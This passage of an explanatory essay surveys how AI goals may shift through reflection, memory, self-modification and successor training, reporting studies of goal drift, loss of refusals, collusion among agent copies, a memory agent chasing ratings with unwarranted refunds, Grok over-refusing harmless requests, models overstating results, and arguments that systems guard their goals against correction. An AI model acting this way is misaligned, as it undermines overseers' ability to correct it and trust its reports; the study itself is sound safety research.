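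Some of this drift may be poor execution. In a harder version, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, and Menon and colleagues counted this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. A similar test in a simulated hospital suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. In every case the goal came from the prompt, so the experiments are much better evidence about how firmly models hold to an instruction than about goals acquired in training.

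In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to tell it to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the instruction to do so was gone and only the record of their own earlier decisions remained. The version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched.

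## What decides which goals survive when a system reflects on them?

In the investment-fund experiments, the model's goal was a sentence in its prompt, which it could reread. With a goal it picked up in training, the model would instead have to work out from its own behaviour and reasoning what it has been pursuing, and the answer could change what it pursues next.

Reflection is a system's reasoning about its own goals and methods, which may change how it pursues those goals. A system is reflectively stable if it can reason about its goals and change them, but leaves them as they are.

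Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that capable systems have a reason to reflect on their goals. Designers may have buried those goals in a complicated algorithm, and a system that expects to modify itself needs to know what they are. If it changed them by accident, that would spoil everything it did afterwards, as judged by its present goals. It also has to settle conflicts between goals, so a robot that likes both chess and checkers must decide how much each game is worth.

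Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes how a language-model agent might start to question its goals during ordinary work. In his example, an agent gathering product reviews finishes sorting the real ones from the fake ones, asks itself why it was doing that, and returns to the user's request. Usually it stops there, but it could also ask why it follows users' requests, and nobody has written down the answer to that. Herd expects developers to train agents to check subgoals against the larger goals they serve, because long tasks require it, and he sees no sharp line that would keep agents from questioning their top-level goals too.

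### Four premises

The worry about reflection has four premises:

1. Training leaves a system with a mixture of drives instead of a single goal.
2. A capable system that reasons about its drives will notice that some of them conflict.
3. It could settle the conflicts in several ways, each of them consistent.
4. The training loss didn't distinguish between these settlements, because the drives agreed on the training cases.

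If all four are true, the loss doesn't determine which goals the system ends up with. Those goals depend on details of how it reflects, which its developers may never have chosen or tested. This unpredictability is alarming only if many of the possible outcomes would be bad for people and people couldn't reverse a bad one.

Soares holds a strong version of the first premise. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no clear location for a goal, and he thinks most of the alignment problem is getting such a mind to stably pursue any chosen goal. His test case is an AI that fills as much of the universe as possible with diamonds. He thinks the difficulty is whether a concern for diamonds would still guide the AI's behavior after it had resolved its internal conflicts. People sometimes respond with training schemes that might make an AI care somewhat about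 diamonds in some situations, but Soares thinks these miss that difficulty.

### Two drives and three settlements

Suppose training gives a household assistant two drives, to do what its owner asks and to protect the owner's health. During training, owners ask only for things like vegetables, medicine and reminders to go for a walk. Both drives lead to the same action every time, so the loss is the same however the assistant weighs them.

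Later, an owner who smokes asks for a carton of cigarettes every week. The assistant has three options, and each drive scores them out of 10:

| Option | Obedience | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the cigarettes | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse, and keep cigarettes out of the house | 0 | 10 |
| Agree a plan with the owner to cut down | 6 | 6 |

An assistant that never reflects might buy the cigarettes on Monday, just after hearing the request, and throw them away on Tuesday, after reading the owner's medical records. That wastes money and serves neither drive, so the assistant has a reason to resolve the conflict. It could decide that obedience is its real goal and that health is just something owners usually ask for, in which case it buys the cigarettes. It could decide that health is its real goal and that requests are usually a good guide to it, in which case it refuses. Or it could give the two equal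 weight and agree a plan with the owner.

Each settled assistant can now consider switching to another settlement. The table gives the score it would expect, by its current standards, from the choice it would make afterwards:

| Current settlement | Switch to obedience | Switch to health | Switch to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Health | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 6 |

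In each row, keeping the current settlement scores highest. All three settlements are therefore reflectively stable, so further reflection of this kind won't move the assistant from one to another. The outcome depends on how the assistant first resolved the conflict, which could depend on something as arbitrary as the day it did so.

Developers could add the smoker to the training cases and mark the plan as the right answer. The weight on obedience would then have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because outside that range one of the other options scores more than 6. That helps a lot, but an assistant with a weight of 0.45 and one with a weight of 0.55 would still disagree when a request allowed no compromise.

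### What Yudkowsky means by fixpoints

A fixpoint of a process is a state that the process leaves unchanged. If someone keeps pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at about 0.739 whatever number they started with. Rounding to the nearest whole number leaves every whole number unchanged, so each one is a fixpoint, and the starting number determines which one results. For example, 2.4 goes to 2 and 2.6 goes to 3.

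In the passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes for one side of the debate, Yudkowsky says that there is something like a single answer to what the world is like, but "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints" for the choice of a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome. On this view, learning facts is like repeatedly pressing a calculator's cosine key, which leads to the same number from any start, while settling on goals is like rounding, where the result depends on the starting number.

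Coherence rules out some sets of preferences. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles until it ran out of money, without ever being better off by its own standards. An agent that examined itself would want to remove that fault. But in the household example, every weight on obedience is coherent, so coherence doesn't determine which weight the system ends up with.

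It's easy to show that several fixpoints exist, but much harder to show that a real system could end up at any of them. Nearly all starting points may lead to goals that people could live with, in which case the number of other fixpoints hardly matters. Herd tries to estimate how likely that is. He agrees with critics that counting every imaginable goal proves nothing, since training selects particular ones. Instead he counts the plausible goals that would explain how current models behave, and asks whether the intended one is likelier than all the others together. For example, a model might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd says he doesn't like how his count is coming out, though he calls the method incredibly inexact.

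### Simpler values or familiar ones

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes a more specific account of how a system might settle conflicts between its goals. A system systematises its values when it starts treating them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping existing values.

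Systematising values can have good or bad results. An AI that values obedience and human morality might systematise them into the broader goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might systematise them into gaining influence over people. An AI's decent values could keep its worse ones in check while they remain separate, but a single broad value might remove that check.

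Gradient descent might simplify the system's values, in which case the loss-landscape reading covers at least part of the process. Ngo compares this simplification to grokking, where a network replaces memorised answers with a general method. But he warns that distance in weight space is probably a poor measure of how much a system's values have changed. A system could keep most of its goals and still switch which are ends and which are means. The system might also simplify its values itself, by reasoning about which new value best sums up the old ones. Later training could then encode that conclusion in its weights, but the loss wouldn't have determined what the conclusion was.

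Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretisation. If an AI values resources in general and developers fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. This could be helpful, because an AI that behaves well for the sake of a hidden goal might lose that goal if the goal rarely affects its behaviour.

He also doubts that simplification would go as far as Yudkowsky fears, producing, for example, an AI that wants only to make tiny molecular patterns. The AI's earlier self would find that goal alien. Artificial networks also have more room and more data than brains, so they may have less need to simplify.

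A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why the urge to systematise would be strong enough to override the values being organised. A system that likes Bob and Alice may find it convenient to think about "people" while still caring about them both as individuals. Ngo replied that general ideas change the things they summarise. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals suited their surroundings, and his theory changed what they meant by it. If two values conflict, a system can keep both and remain unsure what to do in many cases, or it can simplify them and risk changing them greatly.

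Some evidence suggests that reflection needn't lead to simplicity, even in intelligent people. The comments quote the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people stories about disgusting acts that harmed nobody and asked why the acts were wrong. Working-class adults outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia were often baffled that anyone would ask. At the university a few blocks away, 73% of students tolerated one of the stories because it broke no principle about harm. They were the only one of Haidt's 12 groups in which a majority tolerated it. The urge to bring one's values under a single rule seems to depend heavily on upbringing, so an AI's urge to do so may depend on its training. An AI could also deal with conflicts one by one by adding exceptions, much as chess players keep learning exceptions to the rules they started with.

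### When a system protects its goals

Once a system has a definite goal, it has a strong reason to keep it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and accepts an arsonist's suggestion to start burning them. That would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, so it will guard against such changes to its goals. He allows exceptions in three cases: when a goal refers to the system's own stored goals, when a goal takes up too much memory, and when the system can make a threat of revenge credible only by actually coming to value revenge.

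Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that goal alignment is robust to the sharp left turn. If an AI has the right goal before its capabilities take off, it will want to carry that goal through. This is a good reply to the claim that greater intelligence erodes goals. But the argument holds only if the first premise is false or the AI has already settled its conflicts well. The household assistant has no single goal to protect until it settles its conflicts, and then it will protect whatever settlement it reached.

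Herd describes an agent with several goals that realises they compete for its time and that a future version of itself could drop any of them. This gives it a reason to rank the goals and make the ranking permanent, a change Herd compares to a liquid becoming solid. He once hoped this would happen early, while an AI still accepted the goals its developers had given it. He now considers that unlikely by default, because an agent would want to be sure what its priorities were before fixing them permanently.

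Ordinary reinforcement learning gives some protection against goal changes, because an agent that changes its goal halfway through a task will usually fail the task, and training discourages whatever led to the failure. But once the agent stops changing its goal in training, there are no more failures to correct. Herd concludes that this pressure will be about strong enough to prevent goal changes during training, and perhaps no stronger. He suggests that developers deliberately prompt the system to reflect on its goals during training, so that they can correct some of its conclusions, though he doubts they could cover every line of thought.

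### The basin of corrigibility

A corrigible system accepts correction from the people in charge of it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. A system that mostly wants people to be able to correct it will help them find where it falls short, so it should become more corrigible over time. Developers then wouldn't need to get its goals exactly right at the start.

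An invented example shows what this requires. A system has 20 faults in its willingness to accept correction. In each round, people repair half of the faults with its help, and its growing abilities expose 10 more, so the number stays at 20. If it had started with 30, the number would have fallen towards 20. The system stops cooperating if it has more than 40 faults. If a sudden gain in ability exposes 25 faults in one round instead of 10, the number rises to 35, and later repairs bring it back down. If the gain exposes 40, the number rises to 50 and the repairs stop.

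Christiano's argument therefore holds up well for many small errors but less well for the one large jump that Soares predicts. Soares accepts that deference is probably an easier target than all of human values. He objects that having an easier target doesn't give developers a way to make an AI defer, or to keep it deferring once its capabilities generalise.

Beren Millidge's claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities bears on what a reflecting AI would know. If it's easier to learn what people want than how to achieve it, the AI will probably know which settlement people would prefer. The household assistant could work out that its owner would rather have help cutting down. That knowledge would be very useful to an AI that already wanted to defer to people, but it wouldn't make an AI want to. Herd worries about an AI that understands niceness perfectly well and decides that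 niceness was never its main goal.

### Conversations between copies of a model

Real models settle into recurring states when they talk at length with no task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports tests of the model, describes conversations between two copies given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own nature. By the 30th turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times each on average, and one contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

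Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. In one test, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude started by planning a criminal network and ended with verses about a gateless gate.

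Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, before they reached this stage. That fits a feedback loop, which the interviewer raises in *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. Each copy may return the other's warmth slightly amplified. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would double after seven turns and grow 17-fold after 30.

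Some other models do this too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly didn't.

The researchers put the finished conversations in the models' context and tested them again. The models agreed more with moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's standpoint, and less with mechanistic explanations of the world. Every model that had room to improve gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, though GPT-4.1 nano improved only marginally. The gains were larger after conversations that reached the spiritual state, but those conversations came mostly from different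 models than the rest. In DeepSeek, even a conversation about arithmetic made harmful requests less likely to succeed, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the gains. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. When models debated copies of themselves, the debates all started in much the same region of this 384-dimensional space, but each model's debates ended in a different region. Repeating selected debates three times gave similar end regions, and models still ended in different regions when neither copy had a side to defend. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku's partners moved towards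 its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Ko and Geiping's measure of how separate the regions are is less convincing evidence than the repeated debates. It divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and their models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread within each group, so the score can never be below 1, and two identical groups would score 2.

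*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found something similar with a single copy. When prompts kept their attention on their own processing, models from different developers described their supposed experience in unusually similar terms.

In these experiments the models often talked about themselves, which is reflection in a loose sense, but they were never given two conflicting goals to choose between. The experiments are good evidence that a model's own output can lead it to a predictable end state without a loss guiding it, but weak evidence about which goals would survive if the model reconsidered them.

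### Drift in long tasks

The investment-fund tests measure goals more directly. *Technical Report* gave four models a goal and tested them in 20 random variations of the market. It scored drift by comparing each agent's purchases under pressure to change with its purchases without that pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

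When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for making profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With that addition, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test.

Some of the tests looked for a failure closer to what reflection might cause, in which an agent comes to treat a means as an end. The agent first had to pursue one goal as a step towards another, and then notice when the step was complete. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. In the newer version by Menon and colleagues, agents cut emissions for up to 32 steps and then had to return to making profits. Most recent models noticed when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed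 to act on this. When models instead took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the longer first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten more steps.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models resist drift simply because they obey the higher-priority instruction. They gave models one goal in the system prompt, which sets the overall rules, and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often but drifted readily in other tests, so obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of resistance to drift.

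GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once its instructions said explicitly that it should use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. Menon and colleagues suggest that the model may earlier have been unsure what its instructions meant, or may have read them in a way that suited its existing preferences. The second explanation would make this a small example of a system settling an unclear goal in its own favour, but the drift scores are consistent with either. *Technical Report* likewise measures only what agents buy and sell, and makes no claim about their reasoning. These tests measure drift, which can happen without an agent considering what its goal should be.

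### Testing reflection directly

When Herd searched in September 2025, he found no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its own top-level goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues that tested whether models of the GPT-4 era moved sensibly between a subgoal and the goal it served. Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 using a hypothetical future scenario. After some prodding, the model came up with many of his arguments and suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This was one conversation with leading questions, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted.

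He proposes having a second model question the first over many long conversations, while researchers compare the first model's stated goals and behavior before and after. To test the four premises, they could train a model with two known drives that never conflict in training, like those of the household assistant, and then start its reflection from different points. If it ended with different goals each time, Yudkowsky's many fixpoints would be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. If it kept reaching the same goals, developers could learn what those goals were before relying on them.

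## What happens to goals when a system improves itself or trains its successor?

A system that rethinks its goals during a task will usually lose its conclusions when the task ends, because they exist only in that task's context. If it can change itself, it can make them last, for example by saving a note, rewriting part of its own code, training on examples it wrote, or training the model that will replace it.

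Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write such an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W). Here M is the language model, mem its memory, T its tools and W its workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows. After each task, an update rule f produces the next version:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. Designers try to choose f so that the agent is as useful as possible over many tasks, and they typically measure usefulness by performance. As with a training loss, no term in that measure rewards the agent for keeping its goals.

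Gradient descent can change only M. If we also count changes that produce a separate model, there are four kinds of self-improvement:

| What changes | Does gradient descent take part? | Who decides what counts as better? | What determines whether a goal carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | No | Users or the environment, through feedback | Which notes the agent saves, and how it reads them later |
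| Tools and code | No | Usually people, through a test | Which versions pass the test |
| Weights, using self-made data | Yes | People choose the test, the model writes the data | What the data strengthen or overwrite |
| A successor | Yes | People, or the older model if they delegate the choice | The data and objective, and any traits hidden in the data |

Only the gains from notes and tools happen entirely outside gradient descent. When a model trains itself or a successor, gradient updates still produce the gains, but people may no longer choose the data or the objective. Pope's two feedback loops, in which AIs help with AI research and find their own training data, are mostly examples of this kind of training.

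### Notes and memory

Shao and colleagues tested memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work for three rounds on a standard set of real software bugs. Then they asked it to write harmful code, with and without the strategies in its input.

Adding the memories cut the agent's refusals from 99.4% of the requests to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model still had whatever it had learned about refusing in training. Refusals rose to 66.9% when the prompt described the memories as "for reference only" and told the agent to decide for itself.

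It's unclear how much of this came from what the agent had learned. The test compared a prompt with strategies to one without, and a long passage of technical advice might make a model more likely to write code even if the advice didn't come from the agent.

Another of their experiments is closer to a change of goal. They wrote 40 histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback on them. None of the seven models they tested acted unsafely on the next request without a history. When given one, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one example, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

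The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would mislead themselves. They also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

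Until then, serving the customer properly and chasing ratings had presumably led to much the same behaviour, like going for cheese and going for corners in the mouse's maze. In one conversation they led to different behaviour, and the feedback favoured chasing ratings instead of proper service. There was no gradient update, so developers who inspected only the weights would have found no change.

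In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied how a record of past rewards affects a habit deliberately trained into a model. They gave Qwen3-4B extra training to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one.

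Han and colleagues had the models work on easy problems, kept the results in the prompt, and then tested the models on hard problems. One version had learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and another from a reward that included a bonus for using the tool (GRPO).

| Version | Tool use at first | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
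| No extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the original model and ended behind it. Han and colleagues call this a tipping of alignment, but the models also got worse at the task. They had learned a lesson that was true of easy problems and applied it to hard ones. The accuracy figures are also noisy. The DPO version fell to 43.3% after two rounds and was back up to 52.2% after three.

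Their experiment with groups has a clearer tipping point. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided at the same time whether to collude, and each then saw what all the others had done. In one version, collusion succeeded only if at least four copies joined. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if it succeeded and shrank by 20% if it failed. Copies that stayed out kept what they had.

With these payoffs, colluding is worthwhile when it has a better than even chance of success. If every other copy colludes independently with the same probability, we can work out how high that probability must be:

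| Colluders needed, out of 8 | Break-even probability for each other copy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

When the collusion rate is above the break-even point, colluding is profitable and attracts more colluders, but below that point it loses money and copies have a reason to stop. With a threshold of four colluders, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time. DPO training against collusion reduced that to 57.1%, still well above the break-even point, and GRPO training reduced it to 35.7%, almost exactly at the break-even point. Collusion then spread over the following rounds when two or four colluders were enough, while early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. How long the training's effect lasted therefore depended heavily on the threshold, which is set by the environment and not by the model's weights.

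These results would matter more for the sharp left turn if agents also gained a lot of ability from their notes, but so far there is some reason to doubt that they do. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly and try to improve. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says its results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Memory may therefore be changing agents' behavior faster than their abilities, which is a different problem from the one Soares described.

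### Tools and code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the new version would be better. Such proofs weren't feasible in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with testing. A coding agent makes a new agent by editing the program around its language model, including its tools and instructions. The system keeps promising agents in an archive and discards the others. Later rounds can build on any agent in the archive, not only the current best.

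The agent proposes changes, but it can't edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, which people fixed in advance. Those rules determine which changes last. A test score therefore guides selection as the loss guides training, but without gradients.

Nothing in such a process preserves a goal or habit that the test doesn't measure. Suppose an agent's code includes a rule to ask before deleting files, the test doesn't check for it, and each rewrite has a 2% chance of removing it by accident. After 50 generations, only about 36% of lines of descent would still have the rule. If asking also took time that lowered the score, the rule would disappear much faster. Developers can quite easily protect a rule they know about by testing for it or putting it in a part of the program that the agent can't change.

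More recent systems have loosened some of the limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. Developers would have less opportunity to check changes made mid-task than changes stored in an archive.

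Shao and colleagues showed how a harmless-looking change of this kind can affect safety. They used AFlow, a method that searches for better workflows, to improve a system's performance on ordinary programming exercises. The system started with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of search, AFlow had found a workflow that wrote three answers independently and combined them. The system's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

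The language model was still Qwen2.5-72B, and simple arithmetic can account for most of the drop. If three independent attempts each have a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A combining step that prefers a detailed answer to a refusal would therefore refuse about 5% of requests. The attempts weren't fully independent, because the model would refuse some requests far more readily than others, so the close match is partly luck. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful.

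No goal in that system changed. The search selected for performance on programming exercises, where the most complete answer is usually the best, and the same preference for complete answers overrides a model's refusals. An instruction to consider safety when combining the answers raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

Saved tools can also preserve an old mistake. In 25 trials, an agent first did a harmless job, such as extracting the files from an archive into a folder, and could save the tool it wrote. It then got a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second jobs. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check. We can't say how much of the risk came from reuse without a comparison in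 which agents write a new tool for the dangerous job.

Another agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details from customer records. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The agent was still trying to protect people's privacy, but it was relying on an earlier idea of what privacy requires.

### Training on self-made data

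*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes a "self-edit" containing training data and settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary gradient training then uses the self-edit to update the model's own weights.

In one experiment, a small Llama model with a billion weights tried to solve ARC puzzles, which ask for a rule that explains a few examples. For each of 11 training puzzles, it wrote 15 self-edits. The researchers applied each self-edit to a separate copy of the model and checked whether that copy could solve the puzzle's test case. They reinforced only the self-edits that led to a correct answer.

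They then tried the method on eight new puzzles, with five self-edits for each. The updated models were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% when the model wrote self-edits without this training and 0% when it received no update. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew a model of this size could solve with the right training, so the figures don't represent ARC as a whole.

SEAL uses gradient descent in one update to teach the model the contents of a self-edit, and in another to teach it to write self-edits that lead to correct answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes how the model runs or the software around it. In practice, SEAL only lets the model choose data and settings. People write the test and decide how the model's choices update the weights.

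If two self-edits lead to the same correct answer, they get the same score on the exam, even if one also changes the model's behaviour in other areas. This is another example of Yudkowsky's asymmetry, and the loss-landscape reading applies to it. But developers who use this method know less about the training data in advance, and the landscape changes as the model writes new data.

Shao and colleagues looked for such side effects in models that others had already trained this way. One method, Absolute Zero, has a single model invent coding problems and then learn from trying to solve them. All the models they tested became less safe after training on their own data, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They repeated the Absolute Zero training on two models with seven billion weights each and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas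 the customer service agent had collapsed suddenly.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks suited to its current ability. After training itself this way, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

We would expect roughly this kind of gradual decline if safe behaviour depends on weights that the new tasks also use. Gradient descent on coding problems would change those weights, and nothing in that training would preserve the old behaviour. A gradual decline is also easier to notice than the problem in the memory experiment, because developers can measure safety as training proceeds. It was harder to fix, since a short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

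### Training a successor

AI models already train other models to some extent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training turns a text-predicting model into one that follows instructions and behaves in a particular way. A vague prompt leaves more of the choices about data and objectives to the model doing the training.

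The older model might then pass on traits that nobody asked for. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can happen even through data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. A teacher model told to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and a student model trains on the numbers alone. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

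A two-weight model can show how this is possible. Let the model's answer to a number problem be u + v and its fondness for cats be u. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and in the student. Instructing the teacher to love cats has the same effect as raising its u to 1, so it now answers 1 to the number problem. The student learns to give the same answer, and its loss is

½(u + v − 1)²

This is the same loss as in the mouse's maze, so gradient descent again changes both weights equally and takes the student from (0, 0) to (½, ½). Training on just a single number has raised the student's fondness for cats from 0 to ½.

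The student picks up the fondness for cats because, like the teacher, it uses u both for that trait and for number problems. If the student's fondness for cats depended instead on a third weight that number problems didn't use, that weight would stay at 0. A successor whose internal organisation differs from its teacher's might therefore inherit much less.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. Its evidence is from models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers. If the argument is right, companies that train all of a successor's weights have less reason to worry about hidden traits. A taste for cats is also very different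 from a goal such as avoiding shutdown, which would affect how a model plans.

Developers could check what a successor learns from ordinary data by reading samples of it. That wouldn't help with subliminal learning, because the numbers show no visible sign of the trait they transmit. Developers would have to test the successor itself, and those tests can miss goals that show up only in unfamiliar situations.

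An AI that wanted to pass on its goals would also have trouble, because the data it used to train its successor could fit several goals equally well, just as its developers' data did. The successor might end up with goals that neither the AI nor the developers wanted. If, as Omohundro argues, a system will protect its goals, the AI would then have a reason not to build a much more capable successor until it knew how to control one. But this applies only to a system that already has fairly definite goals and thinks ahead about them. A system without such goals could train a successor simply because someone asked it to, as GPT-5.6 Sol might with Luna.

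### How much progress comes from AI's own work?

AI companies disagree about how far they have come toward recursive self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some of the work. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

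The two statements are less contradictory than they seem. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains that the term covers any technique that lets AI systems contribute to later versions of themselves, including an engineer's use of Gemini to debug the code that trains the next Gemini. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

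Automating most of the coding also needn't speed up research much. If coding takes 30% of the time a project needs and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly says of its own figures that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI also reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

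The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied more than half of the increase, AI accounts for over a quarter of current progress. The same calculation gives at least 12% at the low end of the range and at least 33% at the high end.

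That progress includes a great deal of human direction, so it doesn't measure what AI could do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that they hadn't seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

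This was only one method, and a researcher given the same task without having seen the paper might not have found it either. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. People who delegate the training of a successor will often rely on the older model's account of how the training went, so exaggeration would be a problem even if the model had no hidden aims.

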